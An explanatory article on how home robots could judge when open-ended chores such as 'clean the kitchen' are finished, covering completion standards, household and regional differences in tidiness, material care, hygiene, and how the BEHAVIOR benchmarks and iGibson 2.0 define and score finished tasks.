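# How a home robot should decide when an open-ended chore is done

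## What is missing from an instruction such as "clean the kitchen"?

A home robot does physical chores in a dwelling, such as vacuuming, folding laundry or loading a dishwasher. Researchers count it among embodied agents, AI systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them through a physical body or a simulated one in a virtual house. Robot vacuum cleaners, which do one job, have been on sale for more than twenty years. Newer machines, many of them humanoid, take spoken requests and carry out chores with many steps. People phrase these requests much as they would to a housemate, saying "clean the kitchen" or "tidy the living room". A housemate can fill in the missing details from having lived there, but a new robot has to get them from somewhere else.

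The details missing from an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" are mostly about the end of the work: which surfaces count, where things go, how clean is clean enough, and what has to stay as it is. Together they make up a completion standard, the conditions under which the person who wants a chore done would call it finished.

Most robotics research is about whether a robot can do a chore, not whether it knows when the chore is finished. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, explains in *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* why tidying a living room is hard for a robot: objects lie in unpredictable places, furniture leaves only narrow paths, towels and pillows change shape in the hand, and many actions need both hands. A robot could overcome all of these difficulties and still not know how tidy a particular family wants the room.

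### From a request to a stop

Many current designs divide control into layers. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from Grid Robotics, describes three. The top layer, System 2, combines a large general-purpose AI model with software that keeps a memory, maintains the plan and lists the robot's available skills. The model is often a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. It interprets the request and breaks it into steps. System 1 supplies the skills that carry out those steps. Many are control policies, learned programs that turn sensor readings into movements. System 0 keeps the body balanced and executes the movements in real time, without waiting for the layers above.

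Figure's own robots use a similar design. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a middle layer that takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and data on the body's posture, then sends commands to every joint, including those in each finger. The company trained the bottom layer entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments.

In the Grid Robotics scheme, the top layer, System 2, checks the result of each action and then decides whether to continue, retry, change the plan, ask the user or stop. The paper's example is a request to find the red cup and bring it to the dining table. The robot plans to locate, grasp, carry and place the cup. After the grasp it checks that the cup is secure, and at the end that the cup is standing in the right spot on the table. If the grasping skill reports success but the wrist camera shows the cup still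 on the shelf, the robot looks from another side and tries a different grasp.

The same paper lists four questions for the checking step: did the skill accept the request, did the action end, does the physical effect hold, and is the user's intent satisfied? For the cup, the last question is easy to answer because the request specifies the end state, so the robot can check whether the cup is on the table. But "clean the kitchen" doesn't specify an end state, so a robot can confirm that it wiped the counter and put the pan on the rack and still not know whether it may stop.

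Better planning models help with part of this. The Grid Robotics paper cites an early evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outperformed purpose-trained policies on many robotic benchmarks without task-specific training. Such a model has a lot of general knowledge about kitchens, but a person or another source must supply information about the particular kitchen to be cleaned.

### The four parts of a completion standard

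Suppose someone says "clean the kitchen" after dinner and goes out. There are plates in the sink, and the marble counter has crumbs and a ring of red wine on it. A cast-iron pan with fat in the bottom sits on the hob, a half-finished jigsaw covers one end of the table, and a small pile of post lies by the door.

**Scope** is which surfaces, objects and rooms the chore covers. It surely includes the sink and counter. It probably includes the table, since people ate there, but the jigsaw is on it. The post is also in the kitchen, but few people would consider it dirt. Nobody mentioned the floor or the inside of the oven, so it's unclear whether the chore includes them.

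**Target state** is where things should end up, or what condition they should be in. Some people keep a cast-iron pan on the hob and others put it in a cupboard. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, says this sort of knowledge is one of the things a cleaning robot must already have when it enters a new home. For example, it says clothes should ideally go in the hamper or closet, not on the bed. That is a good guess for most homes, but it is wrong if someone has laid out tomorrow's clothes on the bed.

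**Threshold** is how much dirt or disorder may remain when the chore counts as finished, since some always will. A counter can look clear and still feel gritty, and people differ on whether that is clean enough.

A **protected condition** is something the robot must not change or damage while doing the chore. Acids such as vinegar or lemon juice eat into marble and leave dull marks that wiping won't remove. A dishwasher strips the baked-on layer of oil from cast iron, and the pan rusts. A planning model may well have general facts like these. But the robot can't work out from general facts about cardboard and paper whether the jigsaw and the post matter to someone.

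The chore is finished when everything in scope is within the threshold of its target state and the robot has broken no protected condition along the way. In principle, the robot could judge scope, target state and threshold by inspecting the kitchen at the end. To check the protected conditions, it also needs a record of how the kitchen was at the start. For example, if the robot cleared away a jigsaw it should have left on the table, the bare table would look like success without that record.

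The parts can also conflict. Suppose the wine has soaked into the marble and the only cleaner in the cupboard that would remove it is acidic. The robot then cannot satisfy both the threshold "no visible stains" and the protected condition "do not etch the counter", so it needs to know which takes priority. Most people would rather keep the stain, but few would think to say so in advance.

Designers of household benchmarks avoid the problem by defining the end of the task with a goal condition, a formal statement that a computer can check. People talking to a robot in their own kitchen don't write goal conditions, and if they did, different people would write different ones. Suppose two people share the kitchen above, one who cooks there every day and one who mostly eats there and dislikes clutter.

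| Part | The one who cooks | The one who dislikes clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Sink, hob and counter | Everything in view, including table and floor |
| Target state | Pan wiped, oiled and back on the hob | Pan in the cupboard, jigsaw in its box, post in the study |
| Threshold | No food left out; a few crumbs are fine | Nothing on any surface that a hand could feel |
| Protected conditions | The pan's coating, the marble, the jigsaw as it lies, every letter | The marble, every letter |

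Neither resident is being unreasonable, but the robot cannot always satisfy both by adopting the stricter standard. That works for crumbs, but not for the jigsaw, where one resident's protected condition prevents the other's target state, or for the pan, which cannot be both on the hob and in the cupboard. Completion standards do not fall on a single scale from lax to strict, so "when in doubt, clean more" is not a safe rule.

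Some prospective customers have already noticed the difficulty. In September 2026, Live Science's *I doubt my wife would approve of the job the robot did* reported on a poll of over 600 people about humanoid robots and housework. Of these, 42% would hand over their chores and 36% would not trust the robot with their dishes or their data. The headline quotes a reader who would accept the robot but expected their spouse to find fault with the result. This is only one comment under an opt-in poll, and it would take proper surveys and experiments to establish how widely people's standards differ.

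### Stopping too early and over-cleaning

A robot without the right standard can stop too early or over-clean. Stopping too early means leaving the kitchen below the household's standard, for example with crumbs on the counter or fat in the pan. Over-cleaning means working beyond that standard in a way that wastes time, causes wear or makes unwanted changes. Examples include wiping a counter a third time when it was clean after the first, boxing up the jigsaw and throwing out the post.

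Doing too much usually causes more harm than doing too little. Someone who comes home to crumbs can wipe them up or send the robot back. If the robot puts a letter in the recycling, the owner may not find out for weeks, and by then the letter is gone. If it etches marble, a professional has to regrind the surface. The Grid Robotics paper lists irreversible consequences among the constraints that set physical work apart from work on a screen, where an agent can often undo a mistake.

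A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the household wants some particular thing done. Let *a* be the cost of leaving it undone when they wanted it, and *b* the cost of doing it when they did not. If the robot has to choose without further information, doing it is the better bet when

*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*, that is, when *p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crumb left behind wastes one minute of a resident's time and an unnecessary wipe wastes a tenth of a minute. The robot should then wipe whenever the chance that someone wants it exceeds about 9%. A junk letter left by the door also wastes one minute, but throwing away a letter that somebody needed would take 200 minutes of phone calls to fix, so the robot should discard the letter only if it is more than 99.5% sure. The same three-word request therefore covers decisions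 that require very different levels of confidence.

Over-cleaning usually does more harm than stopping too early, but there are exceptions. Raw chicken juice left on a chopping board could make somebody ill, and a tap left running can flood the flat below, while hardly anyone would notice an extra wipe with a damp cloth. How serious a mistake is depends on whether someone can put it right afterwards and how soon they will see it. A robot therefore needs to weigh each action separately, because a general setting for "thorough" or "careful" would be too coarse.

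### Home robots in late 2026

Robots that do general housework exist, but few homes have one. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* found that robots were used commercially for navigation, for example in food delivery and warehouses, but not for most household tasks. Three companies give a fair idea of the progress since then.

Tau Robotics sells cleaning visits by humanoid robot in San Francisco. The service began in the summer with a pilot open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour, CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported. About a month in, it had cleaned more than 50 homes and had a waiting list, according to Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026). Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid by itself, so a person operates the robot from a central location with AI assisting, according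 to humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*.

A reporter from MIT Technology Review booked Tau's robot cleaning service, and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarised the result in November. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. By then Tau had done a couple of hundred cleanings and was charging $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, or $100 for a single visit. Cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl said the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help.

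It can be hard to tell the two kinds of failure apart from outside. With the dripping taps, the robot's claw may have been unable to close them, or the pilot may not have noticed the drips. Only the second would be a failure to know that the job was unfinished. Tau also partly avoids having to decide when a chore is done, because it sells its work by the hour. The work stops when the booked hour is up, whatever state the kitchen is in, and until then a human pilot can use ordinary judgement about what to do next.

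Figure has gone furthest in testing robots without a pilot. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced on 17 September that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds there with no new training. The robots had been trained on these chores elsewhere, but the homes and objects were new to them. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, under blind evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese news report. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports a 9% success rate for a comparison model with the same task training but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour.

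That is a large gain in ability, measured in a test that the company ran itself. The robots did not have to work out what "tidy" meant, because Figure had defined it. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, another Chinese report, sets out the rules. All 13 to 15 toys had to be put away. Towels had to be folded and in the basket, and the bed had to be flat, with the pillows and the corners of the quilt in its top third. Figure gave no partial credit, and a trial failed if a human had to intervene even once for safety. Such strict rules make success easy to measure, but they don't allow for a child who wants the toy castle to stay on the rug until tomorrow.

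The third company, 1X, is taking pre-orders for a humanoid called NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month, with US deliveries due to start in 2026. Fortune (2025) noted that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in 2025. 1X now promises "basic autonomy" for early owners, plus a scheduled mode in which a company expert remotely supervises chores the robot has not learned. 1X says owners can also give NEO a list of chores and a time, then come back to a cleaner home. If NEO does one of these chores on its own, there may be nobody in the kitchen to tell it that the counter is fine and the jigsaw should stay.

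## How much do standards of clean and tidy differ between households, regions and materials?

Most people don't want roughly the same result from a chore, so a robot working in an empty house can't rely on one built-in completion standard. People mostly agree on whether a room is messy but disagree about how much the mess matters, when somebody should deal with it and where the things in it belong. There is decent evidence on how households differ and much less on how regions do. Differences between materials depend mostly on chemistry.

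### Seeing mess and minding it

*Men do see the mess* (Thebaud, Ruppanner and Kornrich, 2019) reports an experiment in which men and women gave the same ratings of how messy a room was. The experiment tested the popular explanation that women do more housework because men don't notice dirt. The 327 men and 295 women were shown a photo of a small living room and kitchen area, either with dirty dishes on the counter and clothes strewn about or in a much tidier state.

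The researchers also told participants, at random, that the room belonged to "John" or to "Jennifer". Both men and women judged the tidy room less clean when told it was Jennifer's, and thought guests would be more likely to disapprove. The photo was the same, so the difference must have come from what participants expected of the person living there.

Pessin and Munger (2026), in *Beyond Text*, ran a much larger experiment with AI-generated pictures. Each of 2,994 US respondents rated five rooms from 0 (not messy at all) to 100. Again, men and women saw the same mess, but this time respondents did not judge women's rooms more harshly. They did assign women more of the responsibility for cleaning, mainly when both partners worked full time. Pessin and Munger suspect that the two experiments' results differ because theirs showed the occupant's face instead of a first name and varied many features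 at once. The evidence that men and women see the same mess is therefore stronger than the evidence that people hold women's rooms to a higher standard.

For a robot, the spread of the ratings matters more than the averages. Tidy rooms averaged about 3 out of 100. Rooms strewn with adults' belongings averaged 77, with a standard deviation of 22, so neither 55 nor 98 was an unusual rating. Some of this spread came from differences between the pictures, which showed either kitchens or living rooms, with cheaper or more expensive furniture, but these differences moved the average by only a few points. People using the scale differently may also account for some of the spread.

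Neither experiment included a half-tidied room, the state in which a robot has to decide whether to stop. To measure people's thresholds directly, researchers would need to show them a series of rooms from messy to spotless and ask at which one they would stop cleaning.

People seem to differ more in what they expect than in what they see. Pessin and Munger's respondents rated children's mess as slightly messier than adults' mess, yet thought a visitor would judge the occupant less harshly for it. The same gap appears when people talk about their own homes. For *How mess becomes pollution*, Abarashi (2026) asked 22 people in New Zealand to photograph five messy and five tidy places at home, then interviewed them about the pictures. One participant, Abby, called her kitchen counter messy but normally left it until her next cleaning day, clearing it straight away only when it became "too crowded".

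Abarashi builds on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place" in her book *Purity and Danger*. In her account, nothing is dirty in itself. Shoes are fine on the floor but dirty on the dining table, where they don't belong. Abarashi adds that people also care how long a thing will be out of place. Hallie, another participant, could put up with a fruit basket in her living room because she was about to take it to a friend's house. Her partner's coat on the sofa bothered her because it might stay there for five minutes or three days.

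Whether an object is acceptable can also depend on where it is and the time of day or occasion. Mabel moved her husband's keys from a display shelf to the dining table, where she didn't mind them. Leo saw little point in tidying the kitchen after a weekend breakfast, because everyone was about to use it again, but he did tidy it before the family watched television. Mary left her husband's cooking spices on the bench except when guests were coming. A robot that learned Mary's standard from a photo taken before a dinner party would put the spices away every night.

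The sample is small, nearly half of the participants were academics or doctoral students, and Abarashi interviewed only one person per home, usually whoever did most of the tidying. The interviews are therefore not evidence of how common these habits are, but they do show that a threshold may depend on the time of day and on what happens next, so a single picture of a finished room can't fully describe it.

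### Where things belong

Target states vary at least as much as thresholds. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drag the same objects onto shelves, counters and other surfaces in the same simulated kitchen and living room. The researchers compared every pair of participants using the Jaccard index, which is the number of placements two people share divided by the number of different placements they made between them. If two people each place ten objects and agree on five, they have made fifteen different placements and score 5/15, or 0.33.

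That was the average for the kitchen. The living room average was 0.22, so two people put only slightly more than a third of the objects in the same place. The researchers suggest that kitchens score higher because their fittings limit the sensible choices, as when a stove makes it natural to keep cooking utensils nearby.

Fashae and colleagues proposed four considerations, which they call constructs, to explain these choices. Participants rated how much each had guided them and how satisfied they were with the result. The last column of the table gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of higher satisfaction rose with each one-standard-deviation increase in a participant's rating of that construct.

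| Construct | Meaning | Example | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial practicality | Things go where they fit the space | Large pans in the deep drawer | 3.0 |
| Habitual convenience | Things in frequent use are easy to reach | The daily mug at the front of the shelf | 1.9 |
| Semantic coherence | Things for the same task go together | Coffee, filters and grinder side by side | 3.1 |
| Commonsense appropriateness | Things go where most people would look for them | Milk in the fridge | 1.6 |

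Commonsense appropriateness was the only construct without a statistically significant link to satisfaction. The researchers think common sense may rule out unsafe or absurd places, leaving the other considerations to decide among the rest. If so, this is a problem for robots, because common sense is what a general-purpose AI model can most easily supply. Fashae and colleagues used GPT-4 to score it. Habitual convenience depends on details such as which mug somebody uses every morning, and a model doesn't have that information in advance.

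The researchers also built a planner that weighted the four constructs according to a participant's questionnaire answers. They tried it on four participants, and it put between 40% and 90% of the objects where the participant had put them. Four people are too few to say how well it would work in general. Low overlap between layouts also does not prove that people would object to each other's kitchens, since participants did not rate one another's layouts and some may have had no strong view about where certain objects should go.

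All of these studies used pictures or photographs, so they leave out people who cannot see them. A blind resident may rely on an object's position to find and identify it. Two tins of the same size feel alike, but the resident can tell them apart if the tomatoes are always to the left of the beans. If a robot swaps the tins while wiping the shelf, the cupboard looks just as tidy, but the resident now needs help or a label-reading app to tell which is which. The resident could also trip over a chair left half a metre from its usual place. In such a home, the position of almost everything is a protected condition, and the robot should put things back exactly where it found them even if another arrangement looks neater.

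### What is known about regions

Most international studies record what people do or say they do, which is only indirect evidence of what they would accept as finished. The best measurements are for washing dishes. *What science knows about our daily dishwashing routine* (Schencking and Stamminger, 2022) reviews a laboratory study in which 289 people from 29 countries washed the same load of dirty dishes by hand. Individuals used between 18.3 and 472.8 litres of water, about a 26-fold range. National averages ran from 34.7 to 160.1 litres, less than a fivefold range. With only about ten people per country, those averages are rough, and nationality would be a poor guide to how a person washes up.

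The cleanliness of the dishes differed much less between countries than the washing methods did. On a scale from 0 to 5, the typical cleanliness score was between 2.2 and 3.0 in every country. The German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest regards anything below 3.5 as unacceptable. Yet in a separate survey of more than 5,000 European households, 88% of respondents gave their own hand-washing one of the top two grades out of five. Many people are evidently content with dishes that a testing laboratory would fail, although the laboratory soiled its dishes to a technical standard, which may have made them harder to clean than an ordinary dinner plate.

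Practices that look like cultural preferences can have practical causes. In another survey that Schencking and Stamminger discuss, 91% of respondents in Indonesia scraped leftovers off their plates before washing, against 52% in Germany. The researchers point out that Indonesian meals more often leave bones on the plate. Habits can also persist after their causes are gone. Rinsing dishes before loading the dishwasher is unnecessary with modern machines, but one account traces the American habit to the energy crisis of the 1970s and 1980s, when people washed with cooler water and machines often left food behind.

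Disinfectant use varies more between regions. A.I.S.E.'s *Cleanliness & hygiene* (2025) covers about 4,600 people in 23 European countries. The share who used a disinfectant, antibacterial or bleach product at home was 59% in the Nordic countries, 68% in Western Europe, 85% in Eastern Europe, 92% in Southern Europe and 93% in the UK and Ireland. A.I.S.E. represents the industry that makes these products, and it surveyed only 200 people per country. Across Europe, only 53% of users said they would apply disinfectant to all kitchen surfaces, so high use in a region doesn't mean that people there want it on everything.

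Some standards also concern how the work was done. *The Meaning of "Hygiene" and Its Linked Practices* describes a low-income urban community in Bangladesh where people explained cleanliness mainly in terms of holiness, with disease prevention second. They treated practices linked to religion as compulsory but compromised on some others. If a household's idea of clean includes how something was washed, a robot can't confirm it has met the standard just by inspecting the result.

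The largest of these surveys is less useful than its size suggests. In *The Determinants of Reported Personal and Household Hygiene Behaviour*, Aunger, Greenland and colleagues (2016) questioned 12,239 people in eleven countries and "the Middle East", which they counted as a twelfth. Having a cleaning routine was the strongest predictor of how much people said they cleaned surfaces, far ahead of whether they thought their neighbours did it. But one statement used to measure routine was "I try to regularly clean the kitchen thoroughly", which is close to a report of the cleaning itself. Their statistical model also fitted the data poorly, and they left differences between countries to a separate paper.

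Good comparative data are scarce on two customs that matter a great deal to a home robot: whether people wear shoes indoors, and whether they wash floors with plenty of water or keep them nearly dry. A family whose children play barefoot on the floor may want it much cleaner than a hallway that everyone crosses in boots, and may object to a robot that has just come in from the street. A bucket of water suits a tiled bathroom with a floor drain but would ruin laminate. Both customs vary within countries and depend partly on the building, so a robot would do better to look at the shoe rack and the floor than to assume that a household follows a national custom.

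A robot that guesses a resident's standards of cleanliness from their personal characteristics risks discriminating against them. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) found that language models proposed for use in robots produced discriminatory outputs when given details such as a person's nationality or religion.

Standards also change over time. Elizabeth Shove's *Comfort, Cleanliness and Convenience* (2003) traces how laundry went from an occasional wash that involved boiling to frequent, cooler washes, often of clothes that are hardly dirty. Washing machines reduced the work in each load, and people washed more. Home robots could have a similar effect. If a robot can mop every day without human effort, people may start to see a floor mopped yesterday as neglected.

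### Why each material needs its own threshold

Some differences depend on the material rather than on taste. If a robot applied the rule "no marks and no grease" to every surface, using the same spray and a wet cloth, this would mostly work on glazed tiles and stainless steel.

It would not work on marble, where the dull marks that acid leaves are places with stone missing. The acid has dissolved calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of marble:

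CaCO₃ + 2H⁺ → Ca²⁺ + H₂O + CO₂

A robot that mistook such a mark for a stain would keep cleaning it, and would worsen the damage if it switched to an acidic limescale remover.

Whether oil counts as grease to be removed depends on the material. A cast-iron pan needs its baked-on layer of oil, which survives a quick wash by hand, and many cooks wipe on a little fresh oil afterwards. The faint sheen this leaves is part of how the finished pan should look, but the same sheen on a wine glass would be dirt.

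Unsealed wood absorbs water and swells. A board that gets wetter on one side can warp, and it may crack as it dries. The robot may have to leave a faint beetroot stain on an unsealed board because the soaking needed to remove the stain would do more harm than leaving it. The robot can safely wipe a lacquered table of the same wood with a damp cloth, but the two surfaces may look much alike to a camera.

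Many people already choose which items go in the dishwasher. In the nine-country survey that compared plate-scraping, respondents most often kept out pots and pans (55%), tall glasses (51%) and wooden items (51%), probably because of size as well as delicacy. In the European dishwashing survey, only 6% said they put everything in the machine.

### Looking clean and being hygienically clean

A surface can look clean without being hygienically clean, which means having so few harmful microbes that it is unlikely to make anyone ill. Inspectors in hospitals and food businesses use swabs because bacteria are invisible, and surfaces that pass a visual check often fail a swab test. In a microbial test, a laboratory grows the bacteria from the swab and counts the colonies, which takes a day or more. A faster test uses an enzyme that glows in the presence of ATP, a molecule found in living cells and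 food residue. It gives a reading in seconds but can't distinguish bacteria from leftover food.

Direct comparisons of people's judgments of cleanliness with bacterial measurements in ordinary homes are hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests that the two agree poorly. Schencking and Stamminger describe a 1956 study that swabbed newly washed tableware in ten American households. Items washed by hand carried between 1 and 6,000 colony-forming units, a count of bacteria able to multiply, when the accepted limit was 100. Nearly everything from a dishwasher was below the limit. The households had finished washing these items and presumably thought them clean.

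People also misjudge whether their own hands are clean. *Food Safety in Home Kitchens*, a review, cites research on consumers who said they washed their hands after handling raw chicken. Between 73% and 100% of their hands still carried *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning.

Wiping can make a surface look better while making it less hygienic. *Evaluation of the kitchen microbiome and food safety behaviors* reports that dish sponges carried a wider range of disease-causing bacteria than the other places sampled in the kitchens of mostly low-income families. *Microbiological contamination of domestic kitchen sponges and associated hygiene practices* warns that using one sponge on the sink, the counter and the utensils may spread microbes between them. A robot that rewipes a clean counter with an old sponge may therefore add bacteria to it.

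A standard of "no harmful bacteria" would be unattainable. The sponge study detected at least one foodborne pathogen in every kitchen tested. Its genetic method also picks up dead bacteria, but an earlier study in Philadelphia, which grew live bacteria from its samples, found one of its target pathogens in 45% of homes. It makes more sense to set the hygiene threshold by risk, with the strictest cleaning where someone has just handled raw meat.

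Households don't reliably match their cleaning to the hygiene risk. Among the disinfectant users that A.I.S.E. surveyed, 58% would disinfect kitchen and bathroom floors, which the association classes as low-risk, but only 45% would disinfect surfaces after preparing raw meat or poultry. Of all respondents, 17% believed that a clean surface is automatically hygienic. A robot that copied its household would copy these mistakes. Chicken juice on a chopping board needs thorough cleaning whatever the residents usually do. A turmeric stain on the same board is harmless, so the residents can decide whether to have it removed.

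## How do household benchmarks define a finished chore?

Household benchmarks define a finished chore by fixing one completion standard before the robot starts. A benchmark is a set of tasks with scoring rules that lets researchers compare robots from different teams. The comparison is only fair if every robot has to reach the same end point, so the designers give each task a goal condition that a computer can check. This leaves differences between households out of the test, even when the designers know about them, as the designers of BEHAVIOR, a family of benchmarks from Stanford University, did.

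### Writing the end of a chore in logic

*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes 100 household activities for robots in simulated homes, such as "cleaning the kitchen only". The activities come from the American Time Use Survey, in which the US government asks people how they spend their days. Each activity has a set of possible starting states and a set of acceptable final states. A robot succeeds if it reaches any of those final states, whatever steps it takes.

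The researchers wrote these conditions in BDDL (BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language), which they designed for the purpose. Its basic units are predicates, statements about one or two objects that are either true or false, such as "the apple is cooked" or "the apple is on the table". "And", "or" and "not" build longer conditions from predicates. Quantifiers set how many objects a condition applies to, such as every apple, at least one apple, or one apple for each basket.

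One of the published examples is "serving hors d'oeuvres". Two trays start on the counter, two sausages in the oven and two cherries in the fridge. In plain words, the goal is that one tray holds every sausage and no cherries, and one tray holds every cherry. In logical notation, the first half is:

∃ tray *t*: (∀ sausage *s*: on(*s*, *t*)) and (∀ cherry *c*: not on(*c*, *t*))

The goal is met when all the sausages are on one tray and no cherries are on that tray. Either tray will do, and the sausages can lie anywhere on it. The oven door is not part of the goal, so a robot can leave it open and still succeed.

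This flexibility was an improvement on some earlier benchmarks, which accepted only particular positions. It suits most chores, but it would not suit a blind resident who tells two tins apart by which one is on the left. If the robot swaps the tins, the goal "both tins are in the cupboard" is still met, and the simulator's original predicates include "next to" but not "to the left of".

A BEHAVIOR goal condition covers the four parts of a completion standard unevenly:

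| Part | How a BEHAVIOR goal condition handles it |
|---|---|
| Scope | The objects in the condition; nothing else affects success |
| Target state | Predicates such as "inside", "on top of", "open" and "cooked" |
| Threshold | Cut-offs in the simulator that turn a measurement, such as the dust remaining, into true or false |
| Protected conditions | Only those that the writer of the definition thought to include |

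BEHAVIOR also measures some side effects separately from success. Srivastava and colleagues proposed six efficiency measures, including how far the robot displaced objects and how many facts about the scene it changed. These are the nearest thing to a general check on protected conditions, but they are totals, so moving a sponge ten centimetres counts the same as moving a piece of the jigsaw that far. Neither movement prevents the task from counting as a success.

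### Whose definition is it?

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of an activity "can differ by time, place, or person". To reflect this, they collected two definitions of each activity from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, paying $15 per definition. They hired only US-based freelancers so that they would be familiar with activities from an American survey.

Each freelancer chose the relevant rooms and objects, then built the starting and goal conditions from visual blocks, without writing code. The researchers had already filled in some missing details. For example, they changed "packing lunches" to "packing four lunches".

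A definition also had to work in at least three simulated homes, which the freelancers could test by pressing a button. This kept impossible tasks out of the benchmark but limited what freelancers could ask for. They could not require a clean kitchen to smell fresh, for example, because the simulator has no smells. Rules about how to do the work are also hard to express, because BDDL describes states and not actions. A household's rule about how to wash a dish could be checked only if the simulator recorded the washing method as a property of the dish.

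Two definitions are enough to show that people can disagree about an activity, but not how widely their standards vary. They also reveal little about differences between places, since both writers lived in the same country. A robot in the benchmark never has to work out which of the two people it is serving, because each definition becomes a separate task with its own goal condition.

### When half the dust counts as clean

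The simulator, not the freelancers' definitions, sets the threshold for dirt. BEHAVIOR first ran in iGibson 2.0, which Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) built to model dirt, temperature and wetness as well as movement. The simulator scatters particles of dust or stain over an object at the start of a task. A particle disappears when the right part of a cleaning tool touches it, though stains need a wet tool.

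The simulator records dust as the fraction of the original particles that remain:

*d* = particles remaining / particles at the start

By default, the object counts as dusty only while *d* is greater than 0.5. Suppose a table starts with 20 dust particles. After the robot removes nine, 11 remain, so *d* is 0.55 and the table is still dusty. After it removes one more, *d* is exactly 0.5 and the table counts as clean, although half the dust remains.

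Because the rule is relative, a dirtier table may keep more dirt:

| Particles at the start | Particles remaining | *d* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0.63 | Dusty |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | Clean |
| 200 | 100 | 0.50 | Clean |

The table with 100 particles passes while the table with five fails, though few people would judge two real tables that way. The simulator also keeps one dust level for the whole object, so the location of the remaining particles doesn't matter. If dust covers the table evenly, a robot can succeed by wiping only the left half.

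Stains follow the same default rule, so a chopping board would count as clean with half of its chicken juice still on it, which falls well short of any sensible hygiene standard. The cut-off matters most for activities whose goal contains a single predicate. Srivastava and colleagues give vacuuming floors and cleaning a bathtub as examples, and for the bathtub the cut-off alone determines whether the robot has finished.

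iGibson 2.0 uses a cut-off to convert a continuous amount of dirt into true or false, and users can change it for each category or model of object. A user could therefore set a stricter limit for chopping boards than for bookshelves. However, a single setting for kitchen counters cannot account for the occasion, and the same counter may need to be cleaner before guests arrive than on an ordinary evening.

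Other predicates involve similar decisions. A drawer counts as open only once it has moved more than 5% of its range, so the simulator classifies a drawer that sticks out slightly as closed. An object counts as soaked after absorbing a single droplet of water, unless the user changes the setting.

The half-the-dust rule is specific to iGibson 2.0. Newer BEHAVIOR benchmarks run in another simulator, OmniGibson, which also models dirt but may use a different cut-off.

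### A thousand chores with one definition each

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the original BEHAVIOR benchmark to 1,000 activities, based on what people wanted robots to do. In a survey, 1,461 people in the United States rated about 2,000 activities by how much they would like a robot to do them, with 50 ratings per activity on a ten-point scale. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and playing games scored lowest. The new benchmark combines the 909 most wanted activities with 91 from the original.

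The survey is good evidence about which chores people would hand over, but it did not cover what a finished chore should look like. Two people may both give "scrub the bathroom floor" ten out of ten, one because they want it spotless and the other because they hate doing it. The new benchmark has ten times as many activities as its predecessor but only one definition of each, so it contains less information about how people's definitions of the same chore differ.

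BEHAVIOR-1K describes objects and materials in much more detail. Li and colleagues drew the objects from 5,000 how-to articles on WikiHow. Crowdworkers, students and the language model GPT-3 then matched each object to the states it can have. For example, an apple can be cooked or sliced but not switched on. The researchers and their annotators also wrote rules for how materials change, such as requiring sandpaper to remove rust.

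A robot needs facts like these, but they describe how to reach a target state, not whether the household would accept the consequences. Suppose the rust is on a cast-iron pan. Sanding it off makes the condition "the pan is not rusty" true, but it also removes the baked-on layer of oil, which many cooks would want to protect. The robot would lose credit only if the definition included the oil layer as a separate condition.

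Five experienced machine-learning annotators checked a sample of the benchmark's definitions and other annotations and approved more than 96.8% of it. This suggests that the annotations are sensible, but it does not show that households agree with them, because a reviewer can approve two definitions that contradict each other. In the kitchen described earlier, one resident wants the cast-iron pan on the hob and the other wants it in the cupboard. A careful reviewer should approve both definitions, so the approval rate would be 100% even though the residents disagree.

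Researchers could measure agreement by having several people define the same chore independently and comparing their definitions. Fashae and colleagues did something similar for object placement and found little overlap, although most of the layouts would probably have looked reasonable to a reviewer. Researchers could also show people the final state of a benchmark task and ask whether they would call the chore finished.

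### Partial credit and the Q-score

Most robots fail to finish most long chores, so a score of pass or fail would reveal little about their progress. BEHAVIOR therefore uses the Q-score, which is the share of a task's subgoals that the robot has met. If there are several ways to satisfy the goal, the scoring program uses the one that gives the highest share:

*Q* = the highest value, across all ways of meeting the goal, of (subgoals met / subgoals required)

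For the hors d'oeuvres, the sausages can go on either tray, so there are two ways to meet the goal. The program compares the robot's work with both and keeps the better score.

A simpler example from Srivastava and colleagues is packing a lunch. The goal has four conditions: the hamburger, the water and the apple are each in the basket, and the basket is on the counter. A robot that packs the food but forgets the water meets three of the four, so its *Q* is 0.75. Taken literally, the formula would give 0.25 to a robot that did nothing, because the basket starts on the counter.

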